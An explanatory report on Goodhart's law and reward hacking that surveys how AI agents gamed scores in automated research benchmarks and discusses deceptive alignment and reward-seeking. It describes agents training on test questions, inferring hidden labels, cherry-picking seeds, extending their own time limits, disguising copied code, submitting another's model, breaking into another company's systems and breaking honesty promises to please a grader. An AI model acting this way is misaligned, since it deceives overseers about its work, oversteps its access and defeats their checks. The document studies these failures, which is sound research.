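In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause this, which often occur together.

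Random error in a score is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If the score is true quality plus random error, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, as when the best of 64 equally good algorithms seems to beat the baseline. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but the effect is mild. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, expected quality still rises with the score, only more slowly, so the highest-scoring candidate is overrated but still the best choice.

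In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to candidates unlike the ones for which the score was a good guide. The relationship between score and quality may always have been a simplification, or it may change beyond some point. In the search for Lion, for example, many programs did worse on larger tasks as their design scores rose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. An extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

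Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Among programs that train the same model on the same data, a lower loss is good evidence of a better optimiser. But a designer that can edit the whole program can also lower the loss by making the model bigger, which doesn't improve the optimiser. Some *MLS-Bench* agents did this when the researchers removed the limit on model size.

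Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras until people started breeding them. Rewarding an AI agent for a score creates a similar incentive, and the agent can raise its score through any of the other three mechanisms. The agents in Epoch's InnovationEval, for instance, repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, so their scores rose because of noise.

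It is harder to determine whether those reruns were adversarial, and Owen and Bye left open how far they were intentional. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that identifying the kind of failure requires evidence of its mechanism, not just a symptom such as an inflated score. The distinction matters because retraining with new seeds would expose a lucky winner but not a gain that came from a bigger model.

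Errors in a measure can also do serious harm without any adversary if a few of them are enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure too hard is merely useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Harm is more likely when the tail is long.

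Suppose that one program in 10,000 triggers a bug in the evaluator and gets the top score although it learns nothing. A random search of 100 programs has about a 1% chance of including such a program. A search of 100,000 is almost certain to include one, and the search will select it. Someone who had run only small searches would have seen the algorithms get better as the searches got larger.

### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

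Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the expected return J under one and lowers it under the other:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true return.

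Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable despite leaving out the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

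But that is true only if the robot must clean each room either always or never. Suppose it can also clean the attic half the time. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores an average of 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1. The proxy is now hackable, because switching from the first policy to the second raises the score but leaves the owner worse off.

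Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens. Once an agent may choose any probabilities for its actions, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant. The proof is short for agents that can remember a coin toss:

1. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both of them, and another is worst under both.
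2. The agent tosses a weighted coin and follows the best policy with probability λ, and otherwise the worst. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected returns rise in a straight line from their lowest to their highest value.
3. Take any other policy π. Some mixture has the same return as π under the first reward, say at λ = 0.4, and some mixture has the same return as π under the second, say at λ = 0.6.
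4. The mixture at λ = 0.5 is then better than π under the first reward and worse under the second, which contradicts the assumption.
5. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

A longer argument covers agents without such a memory. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help either, because the same theorem applies to them.

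The result changes if the set of policies is finite. Then, as long as at least two policies behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A search for algorithms also compares a finite list of programs, so by analogy a safe design score may exist for that list. But nobody can recognise it without knowing the true quality of the programs.

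Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. By their definition, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because a policy of solving climate change would be far better but earn nothing, although a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find it. They call the definition "arguably too strict".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, which counts a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under some ordinary base policy. That policy also sets the threshold for deciding whether an optimised policy has hacked the proxy. In algorithm design, the human-made baseline could serve the same purpose. A design score would then count as hacked if the new algorithm beat the baseline on the score but was worse in true quality.

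### Over-optimisation curves

These theorems show what can go wrong, but not how soon. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the experiment replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose "gold" score counted as true quality. The researchers used its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models.

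They then optimised answers against the proxies in two ways. One was RL. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold score R followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would raise the proxy score but lower the gold score to 0.66.

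The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though this may depend on the settings.

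Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, since simple noise would only have slowed the score's rise. They expected no adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. The measurements are therefore better evidence about how a proxy fails when models aren't manipulating it than about the agents of 2026.

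Some methods train a language model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold score. Over-optimisation still occurred without an explicit proxy, and correcting for long answers did not prevent it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the position of the peak must depend on how many human comparisons the proxy is based on. A developer with few comparisons therefore can't simply copy the amount of optimisation used by a developer with many.

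Experiments on searches for learning algorithms show only parts of such a curve. In *MLS-Bench*, a few rounds of revision usually improved performance in unfamiliar settings too, while a long evolutionary search reduced it. These results are consistent with a peak between the two, but the experiments covered too few tasks to locate it.

### When a different reward works better

It would be easy to conclude that a trained agent should always learn from exactly the quantity that people care about. Research on the optimal reward problem shows that this is wrong. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward from which an agent learns from the fitness that measures how well it has done. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness:

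r* = arg max over r of E[ F( h(A, r, M) ) ]

Here h is everything that happens while agent A learns in environment M with reward r, F is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments. This is the same nested optimisation as in algorithm design, and the reward is the part that the outer loop may change.

In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst. The best one penalised hunger slightly more when the agent was also thirsty, with a reward of −0.05 instead of −0.01. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. However, when avoiding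 thirst was rewarded too strongly, the agent neglected food.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attributed such results to the agent's limits. They studied a simulated bird looking for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. In one version, the bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square, and it did not remember which squares it had already checked. The agent's designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible.

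| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Limited agent, rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Agent that moves at random | 0.0060 |
| Limited agent, best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Agent that keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

The limited agent did far worse than random when its reward matched the builder's goal exactly. The best reward gave a weight of only 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the agent had not tried recently in the same place. This made the agent search systematically and raised its performance to about 65% of what it achieved without its limits.

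In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A different reward helped most at intermediate depths, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would. At a depth of eight, the bird could plan all the way to any worm, and no other reward could improve on the builder's own. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this is general, so such rewards can help less as agents become less limited. They found these rewards by trying many in simulation. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a gradient method that improves the reward while the agent is learning.

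DiscoRL fits the same pattern. Its agents learn partly from predictions that have no assigned meaning, and the outer loop keeps whatever leads to more points in the game. A difference between what an agent learns from and what people want is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a fault. The bird's odd reward was safe because the researchers judged it by worms eaten, which was exactly what they wanted. If the outer score had also been a poor proxy, the search would have found a reward that produced high scores on that proxy.

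A reward designed around one agent's limits may also work badly for a different agent. Most of the bird's reward was for doing something new, so a bird that could see the worms would probably waste time wandering if it were given the same reward.

### When is optimising a proxy harmless?

Any one of four conditions is enough:

- Among the candidates that the search can reach, a higher score never goes with lower quality. Atari games come close to this.
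- The only error is independent noise without a long tail. The highest score is then the best bet, although it takes a fresh test to find out how good the winner is.
- The search can't change anything that the score leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a gain on the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, if the proxy values the included attributes correctly. Benchmarks that fix the model's size partly achieve this.
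- The search makes only small changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a partial proxy is safe near the starting point if it includes the attributes that matter most there and the machine never gives up an omitted attribute for nothing. In the two-property example, extra effort is worth more on a than on b until the split is even, and after that the reverse is true.

All four conditions are partly about true quality, so nobody can confirm them from the score alone. How much this matters depends on the kind of algorithm. With enough compute, people can measure most of what they want from an optimiser by training a full-sized model to the end, comparing its loss with the baseline's, and recording the time and memory used. For a method that shapes how an AI assistant behaves, true quality includes things like whether the assistant is honest when nobody is checking, which a longer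 or larger training run does not measure.

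## How have AI designers gamed the scores they were given?

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents far outscored two human researchers on a problem in AI safety. The same agents also found several ways of raising the score that nobody had foreseen. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call them Automated Alignment Researchers, or AARs. (Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend.)

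### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker language model labels training data, with some mistakes, and a stronger one learns from those labels. Researchers use this setup to imitate a situation in which people may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using judgements that are sometimes wrong.

Here the teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student a newer one with 4 billion. In the main task, a model sees two chatbot replies and has to pick the better one. In two other tasks, it judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem or a piece of code is correct. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

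PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student with 64.6% accuracy has a PGR of 0.23, and one with 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student that is less accurate than its teacher has a negative PGR.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each could propose ideas and train models in its own sandbox, and the agents shared findings and code. The sandboxes held no correct labels for the training or test data. The agents sent their predictions to a server, which returned only the PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, their best method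 had a PGR of 0.97.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow made the agents perform worse because they could no longer try a quick, small experiment before committing to a full one. The agents in the Princeton shadow evaluation, which had no score to improve, used their freedom much less well.

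One of the better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each of the teacher's labels. Suppose the student's own first impression gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. On questions like this one, the teacher picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

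so the method overrides the teacher and trains the student towards A. It then uses the trained student's opinions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and repeats.

The human score of 0.23 came from a week of tuning existing methods. The agents had 800 hours and unlimited access to the scoring server, so the human score doesn't measure what two researchers could have invented with the same resources.

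### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's initial predictions, which were poor for code.

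The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the Bayesian method above, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 has therefore not been tested on that system.

The researchers found that the production model's initial predictions were too weak to correct many labels, which may explain why the trial failed. If the student gives A a 52% chance instead of 70%, the same calculation yields 0.42, which leaves the teacher's label unchanged. They suspect that their method of eliciting the model's predictions was too crude, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B.

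### The exploits

The researchers had put a lot of work into making the tasks hard to game, but the agents found four kinds of exploit:

- Lucky seeds. Agents trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the model that scored best. In an extreme case, an agent used that model to train the next generation and repeated the process.
- Inferred labels. By watching how the score responded to changes in their predictions, agents worked out the correct answers to a few test questions.
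- Running the code. Agents wrote tests for the programs they were supposed to judge and ran them, so neither the teacher nor the student had to judge anything.
- Patterns in the data. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so one agent had the student always choose it. On the code task, agents worked out which programs came from the same language model and which groups were more often correct.

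None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting how many times agents could get a score helped only when the limit was about ten times in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, agents rationed their attempts and used the same exploits again.

Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used such exploits, and it had chosen the chat task for the search because that data was harder to game. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues concede that unlimited scoring had in effect made the test set part of the search. The 0.97 is therefore a design score. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence that the agents found a real improvement, and the 0.47 on code suggests that the size of the gain depends heavily on the task.

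Anthropic has since had Claude train models to score better on public benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy. If Claude took a shortcut in that work and nobody noticed, a model could look more honest than it is.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a more practical task. Each agent had ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve a base model, which has learned only to predict text, as much as possible on one benchmark. The study used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks. Agents could search the web and use any training method, but they could not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation program or submit a different model. Another language model inspected the code afterwards, and any run it flagged received the original base model's score.

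| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Official versions made by human teams | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 |
| Base models with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Base models without examples | 7.5 |

Much of the agents' gain over 7.5 probably comes from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since showing them a few worked examples helps almost as much. The official versions were trained with far more compute, but they have to be good at many tasks, whereas an agent could specialise. One agent raised a Gemma model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67%.

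Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning (GRPO), and only as a second stage. PostTrainBench therefore measures how well agents apply known training methods more than whether they can invent new ones.

Later models have scored closer to the human teams. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores of 36.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 on one of the four base models, compared with 44.8 for the official version.

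An audit of the agents that Rank and colleagues added to the benchmark flagged contamination 23 times, meaning that test material had got into the training data. Most often, an agent downloaded the benchmark's questions and trained on them. Others copied test questions into scripts that were meant to generate new examples, or used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the benchmark. Some studied which test questions their model got wrong and wrote training data to target those failures. In a separate case, Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official version of the model as its own work.

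Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, accounted for 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding things to exploit. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, and Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, both near the bottom of the ranking, also cheated. With so few agents and a single language model as judge, these counts can't establish a trend in either direction.

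### Two earlier cases

Agents were trying to get around rules in machine-learning experiments well before 2026. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proposed experiments, ran them and wrote papers about the results. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

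In 2025, METR reported frequent reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering tasks, especially by OpenAI's o3. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, the models in METR's cases exploited the evaluation software or visible tests. They caution that such cases come from particular set-ups and can't be used to determine how common the behaviour is in general.

A participant in a BlueDot AI safety course repeated a RE-Bench task on speeding up a training program. The o3 model cheated in all ten runs. Telling it explicitly that it had to train the model and could not copy a reference model made no difference. Adding one line that threatened disqualification reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment covered only one model on one task.

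### Do stronger models cheat more?

Later tests give less reason to rely on warnings. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents small prediction tasks with a shortcut planted in the data. In one, every row of data belongs to an entity, such as a customer or a device, and the quantity to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is the row's 50 measurements and b is an offset that differs from entity to entity. An honest model learns β. A model can also look up an entity's earlier values and so recover b, which works on the public test because the same entities appear there. On a hidden test with new entities, the advantage vanishes.

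Judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 60.2% when the instructions mentioned only the score and 54.0% when they warned against this kind of shortcut. It was also higher with 100 rows of data than with 100,000, probably because a legitimate model is easier to fit when there is more data.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, similarly found that most models cheated more as text-based games with planted loopholes got harder. Models that remembered earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started, which is a bad sign for research runs that last for days.

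Several of the same models appear in these tests, and their records vary a lot:

| Model | PostTrainBench | BAITBENCH | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 flags in 84 runs | 76.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No flags | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Flags on 4 benchmarks | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was not found gaming its score on one machine-learning test, but it took the shortcut in most runs of another. Kimi K2.5's low shortcut rate on BAITBENCH is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. It took the shortcut in 46.8% of the rest.

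*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of newer models, covering ten kinds of work, from writing stories to designing proteins. Each task makes it clear that the agent should do its own work, but includes a clue to something such as a hidden answer file. An agent that notices the clue is counted as cheating only if it opens the file.

| Model | Cheating rate, all ten categories | Software engineering only |
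|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% |

Cheating rates in software engineering, the category closest to writing training code, are much lower than the averages, perhaps because developers have concentrated on stopping cheating there. None of the ten categories is AI research, so these rates can't simply replace the ones from BAITBENCH or PostTrainBench.

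Phan and colleagues also report that earlier models cheated less even when they found an opportunity, in a comparison that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cheating has therefore probably increased between generations, but ability alone doesn't determine how much a model cheats. A stronger model finds any given task easier, which should give it less reason to cheat, but people also give it harder tasks, and it is better at spotting loopholes. Claude Opus 5.5's low rate, which covers only the opportunities that the researchers planted, suggests that training matters at least as much as ability.

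Reward gaming can now do harm beyond inflating scores. Phan and colleagues mention an incident during an evaluation with reduced safeguards, in which OpenAI's agents compromised research infrastructure and then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

### Three kinds of exploit

| Kind | Cases | Why the gain is not what it seems |
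|---|---|---|
| Changing the evaluation | The AI Scientist extending its time limit; an agent in an early version of PostTrainBench rewriting the evaluation software | The result no longer answers to the original test |
| Using information that should be hidden | Inferred labels; test questions in the training data; a copied reference model | The agent had the answer, or someone else's finished work |
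| Meeting the metric by a shortcut that holds up on new data | Choosing the most common answer; grouping programs by the model that wrote them | The method works, but it doesn't solve the problem that the task stood for |

An agent that runs an algorithm with many random seeds and keeps the best result is making weak use of hidden information, because each score reveals a little about the test set. The reruns in InnovationEval are an example.

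An agent that changes the evaluation or uses hidden information usually breaks an explicit rule, and a clean test of its work exposes this. But a shortcut that generalises may break no rule. The agent that chose the most common answer, for example, did not tamper with anything or see hidden labels. Researchers normally catch shortcuts by testing on a different kind of data, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that high-scoring ideas built on such shortcuts still worked on their out-of-distribution tests. Those tests used problems from a different competition for mathematics and harder problems for code. The shortcuts planted in BAITBENCH are easier to condemn because they are designed to fail on hidden data.

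Choosing the most common answer and running a program to see whether it works are exploits only because of the experiment's purpose. Both are good methods for someone who just wants correct answers, but weak-to-strong supervision stands in for a future in which people supervise a system whose work they can't check. In that future there may be no test to run, and the system's most common answer could be a mistake it makes consistently. A method that depends on these aids doesn't show how to supervise a system without them.

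Whether something is a shortcut therefore depends on a purpose that may not be stated in the score or the rules, and reasonable people can disagree about it. The *MLS-Bench* agents that submitted bigger models were at fault only because the benchmark was meant to compare algorithms, and the AI4AI-Bench agents that solved Sokoban without RL would be at fault only in a study of RL. Even the lookup in BAITBENCH is sound statistics for a company whose customers return. It becomes a mistake when the model has to work for new customers, and the instructions in half of the runs didn't mention that requirement.

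### Which agents knew they were breaking a rule?

An evolutionary search over programs keeps whatever scores well, so it can't know that it is cheating. A language-model agent has read its instructions and writes down some of its reasoning, which can show whether it recognised that it was breaking them.

In the clearest case, from CheatBench, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein as a test of its own ability. After seven designs failed, it wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities, "so I shouldn't look at or copy it". In its next action it opened the colleague's file. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled part of a training script as exact test questions with the correct answers. In another run it added a suffix to the names of copied functions without changing their contents, which Rank and colleagues read as an attempt to hide the copying.

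An agent that knows it is taking a shortcut may not see anything wrong with it. For six of the seven agents in BAITBENCH, a judge found signs of awareness in at least 88% of the runs that counted as reward hacking. These signs included naming the shortcut, but DeepSeek V4 Pro usually presented it as a successful strategy.

Other agents broke rules openly. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model and wrote in a note in its code that it had done so, explaining that its own training had produced garbage. Gemini 3 Pro changed a setting in its trained model so that the evaluation program would use a different prompt format, and told the user in its final message. Neither result should count, but a person who read the output would not have been misled.

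Some breaches look more like lapses. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was allowed to use an OpenAI key only for evaluation, and after two and a half hours it noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key. Around the seventh hour, after many failed attempts, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see. The same model often trained on test questions for function calling because the dataset's "train" section contained them, a mistake a person could easily make.

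It is harder to tell whether the AAR exploits were deliberate cheating. Noticing that one answer is usually right is ordinary data analysis, and the agents had been told to raise the score. Inferring labels from the server's replies is more suspect, because the setup was meant to keep those labels hidden. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues report what the agents did, not whether the agents thought it was allowed, so there is no good basis for calling it deliberate.

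An inflated score needs the same correction whatever the agent intended. Intent matters more when deciding what to do about the agent. A correctly labelled dataset would have prevented GPT-5.1 Codex Max's mistake with the test questions, but Claude Opus 5 opened the file after stating the right rule in its own words.

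## Can a training method with a good score give agents goals nobody wanted?

A training method can earn a good design score without any cheating and still produce agents that nobody would want, because the score measures how well the trained agents did on certain tasks, not why they did well. Two methods with equal scores can produce agents that differ in their goals, their habits, or how easily people can check their written reasoning.

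Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An agent is trained in mazes where every door is red, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for anything red earn the same reward. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and a red object that isn't a door. If one update rule tended to produce door-seekers and another tended to produce red-seekers, a search over update rules would score both rules equally. Testing on held-out mazes would reveal the difference only if somebody thought to change the colour of the doors.

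### Learned optimisers with their own objectives

Hubinger and colleagues worried most about trained models that are themselves optimisers, meaning systems that search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap holds water in very well, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and although the models it produces usually aren't, a network that learned to plan ahead would be one.

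The argument has four steps:

1. Training selects a model for its performance on the training objective.
2. On some tasks, a model that does its own searching performs best, so training may produce one. Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser.
3. Nobody writes this model's internal objective. Training keeps whatever objective leads to good performance in the training environment.
4. Several objectives may do equally well there and lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so the model may skilfully pursue the wrong one.

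Their most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model has its own objective, understands what training rewards, and performs well only to further that objective. Such a model would score highly throughout training.

A toy model supports the second step. Suppose that training has a fixed amount of optimisation P to spend, and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a model that can do an amount x of its own searching costs f(x). Training spreads the rest over the N situations, but the model can apply all of its own searching to whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is

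(P − f(x)) / N + x

With the made-up values P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best amount of internal search grows with the variety of the environment:

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of internal search | Total per situation | Total with no internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Internal search makes little difference with two situations but doubles the total with twenty. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on many questionable assumptions. They had no experimental results, and they thought that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous learned optimisers.

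### Does the argument apply to an update rule?

Hubinger and colleagues explicitly set aside systems whose task is to design optimisers. A learned update rule is also an optimiser, but only because optimisation is its task.

Whether such a rule could have an unwanted objective of its own depends on what it consists of. Lion is a line of arithmetic, which is too simple to contain an objective. DiscoRL's network, which sets targets for predictions whose meaning nobody chose, could more easily contain one. But its inputs are rewards and probabilities, not observations of the agent's environment, so it has little information to plan with. The argument applies most directly to recurrent networks that learn through their activations, because the same network both learns and chooses actions.

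In most automated design, the risk lies in the trained agent. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a training procedure's own biases affect which well-performing model emerges. A bias towards simple models favours learned optimisers, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than a long list of turns. A penalty on running time makes them less likely. Update rules and loss functions also carry such biases, and an outer loop can change them while selecting only on the score.

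More variety in the design tasks doesn't necessarily increase N in the toy model. DiscoRL's larger search used 103 environments, but each agent learned in only one of them. In RL on language models, by contrast, a single model trains on many tasks, and most of the experimental evidence comes from this setting.

### Training that makes models side with their grader

The experiments in the rest of this section tested training methods designed by people, so applying their results to methods designed by AI systems is an inference.

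In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a faithful one behave identically, so no training score can distinguish them. Adding more training tasks may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards still gets full marks.

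The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. The other party was OpenAI's leadership, the users or, as a control, EU law.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
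3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how far their behaviour differed.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognise that as a test. GPT-5.5 did, and wrote its code in the style users were supposed to prefer. The second party is necessary because early trials without one gave misleading results. A model that learned what one party liked often concluded that the others would like it too.

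The main experiment used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish a coding job only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
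| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's, so the late checkpoint mostly followed the grader's preference over that of the company training it.

The pattern also appeared in choices that don't matter, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew during the run on average across 14 coding tests, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the late checkpoints were probably not just more suggestible in general. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average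 shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the main result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, so it can't overturn the result for o3, but it does suggest that RL doesn't always make models reward-seeking. If so, the effect depends on something about the model or the training, which a designer might change without anyone noticing.

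### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely, even though variety in training is the usual remedy for overfitting. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough.

To see why this could happen, suppose a training run has 1,000 updates, spread evenly over its environments. With 10 environments, at most 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works in only one of them. With 100 environments, at most 10 can. In both cases, all 1,000 updates can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards.

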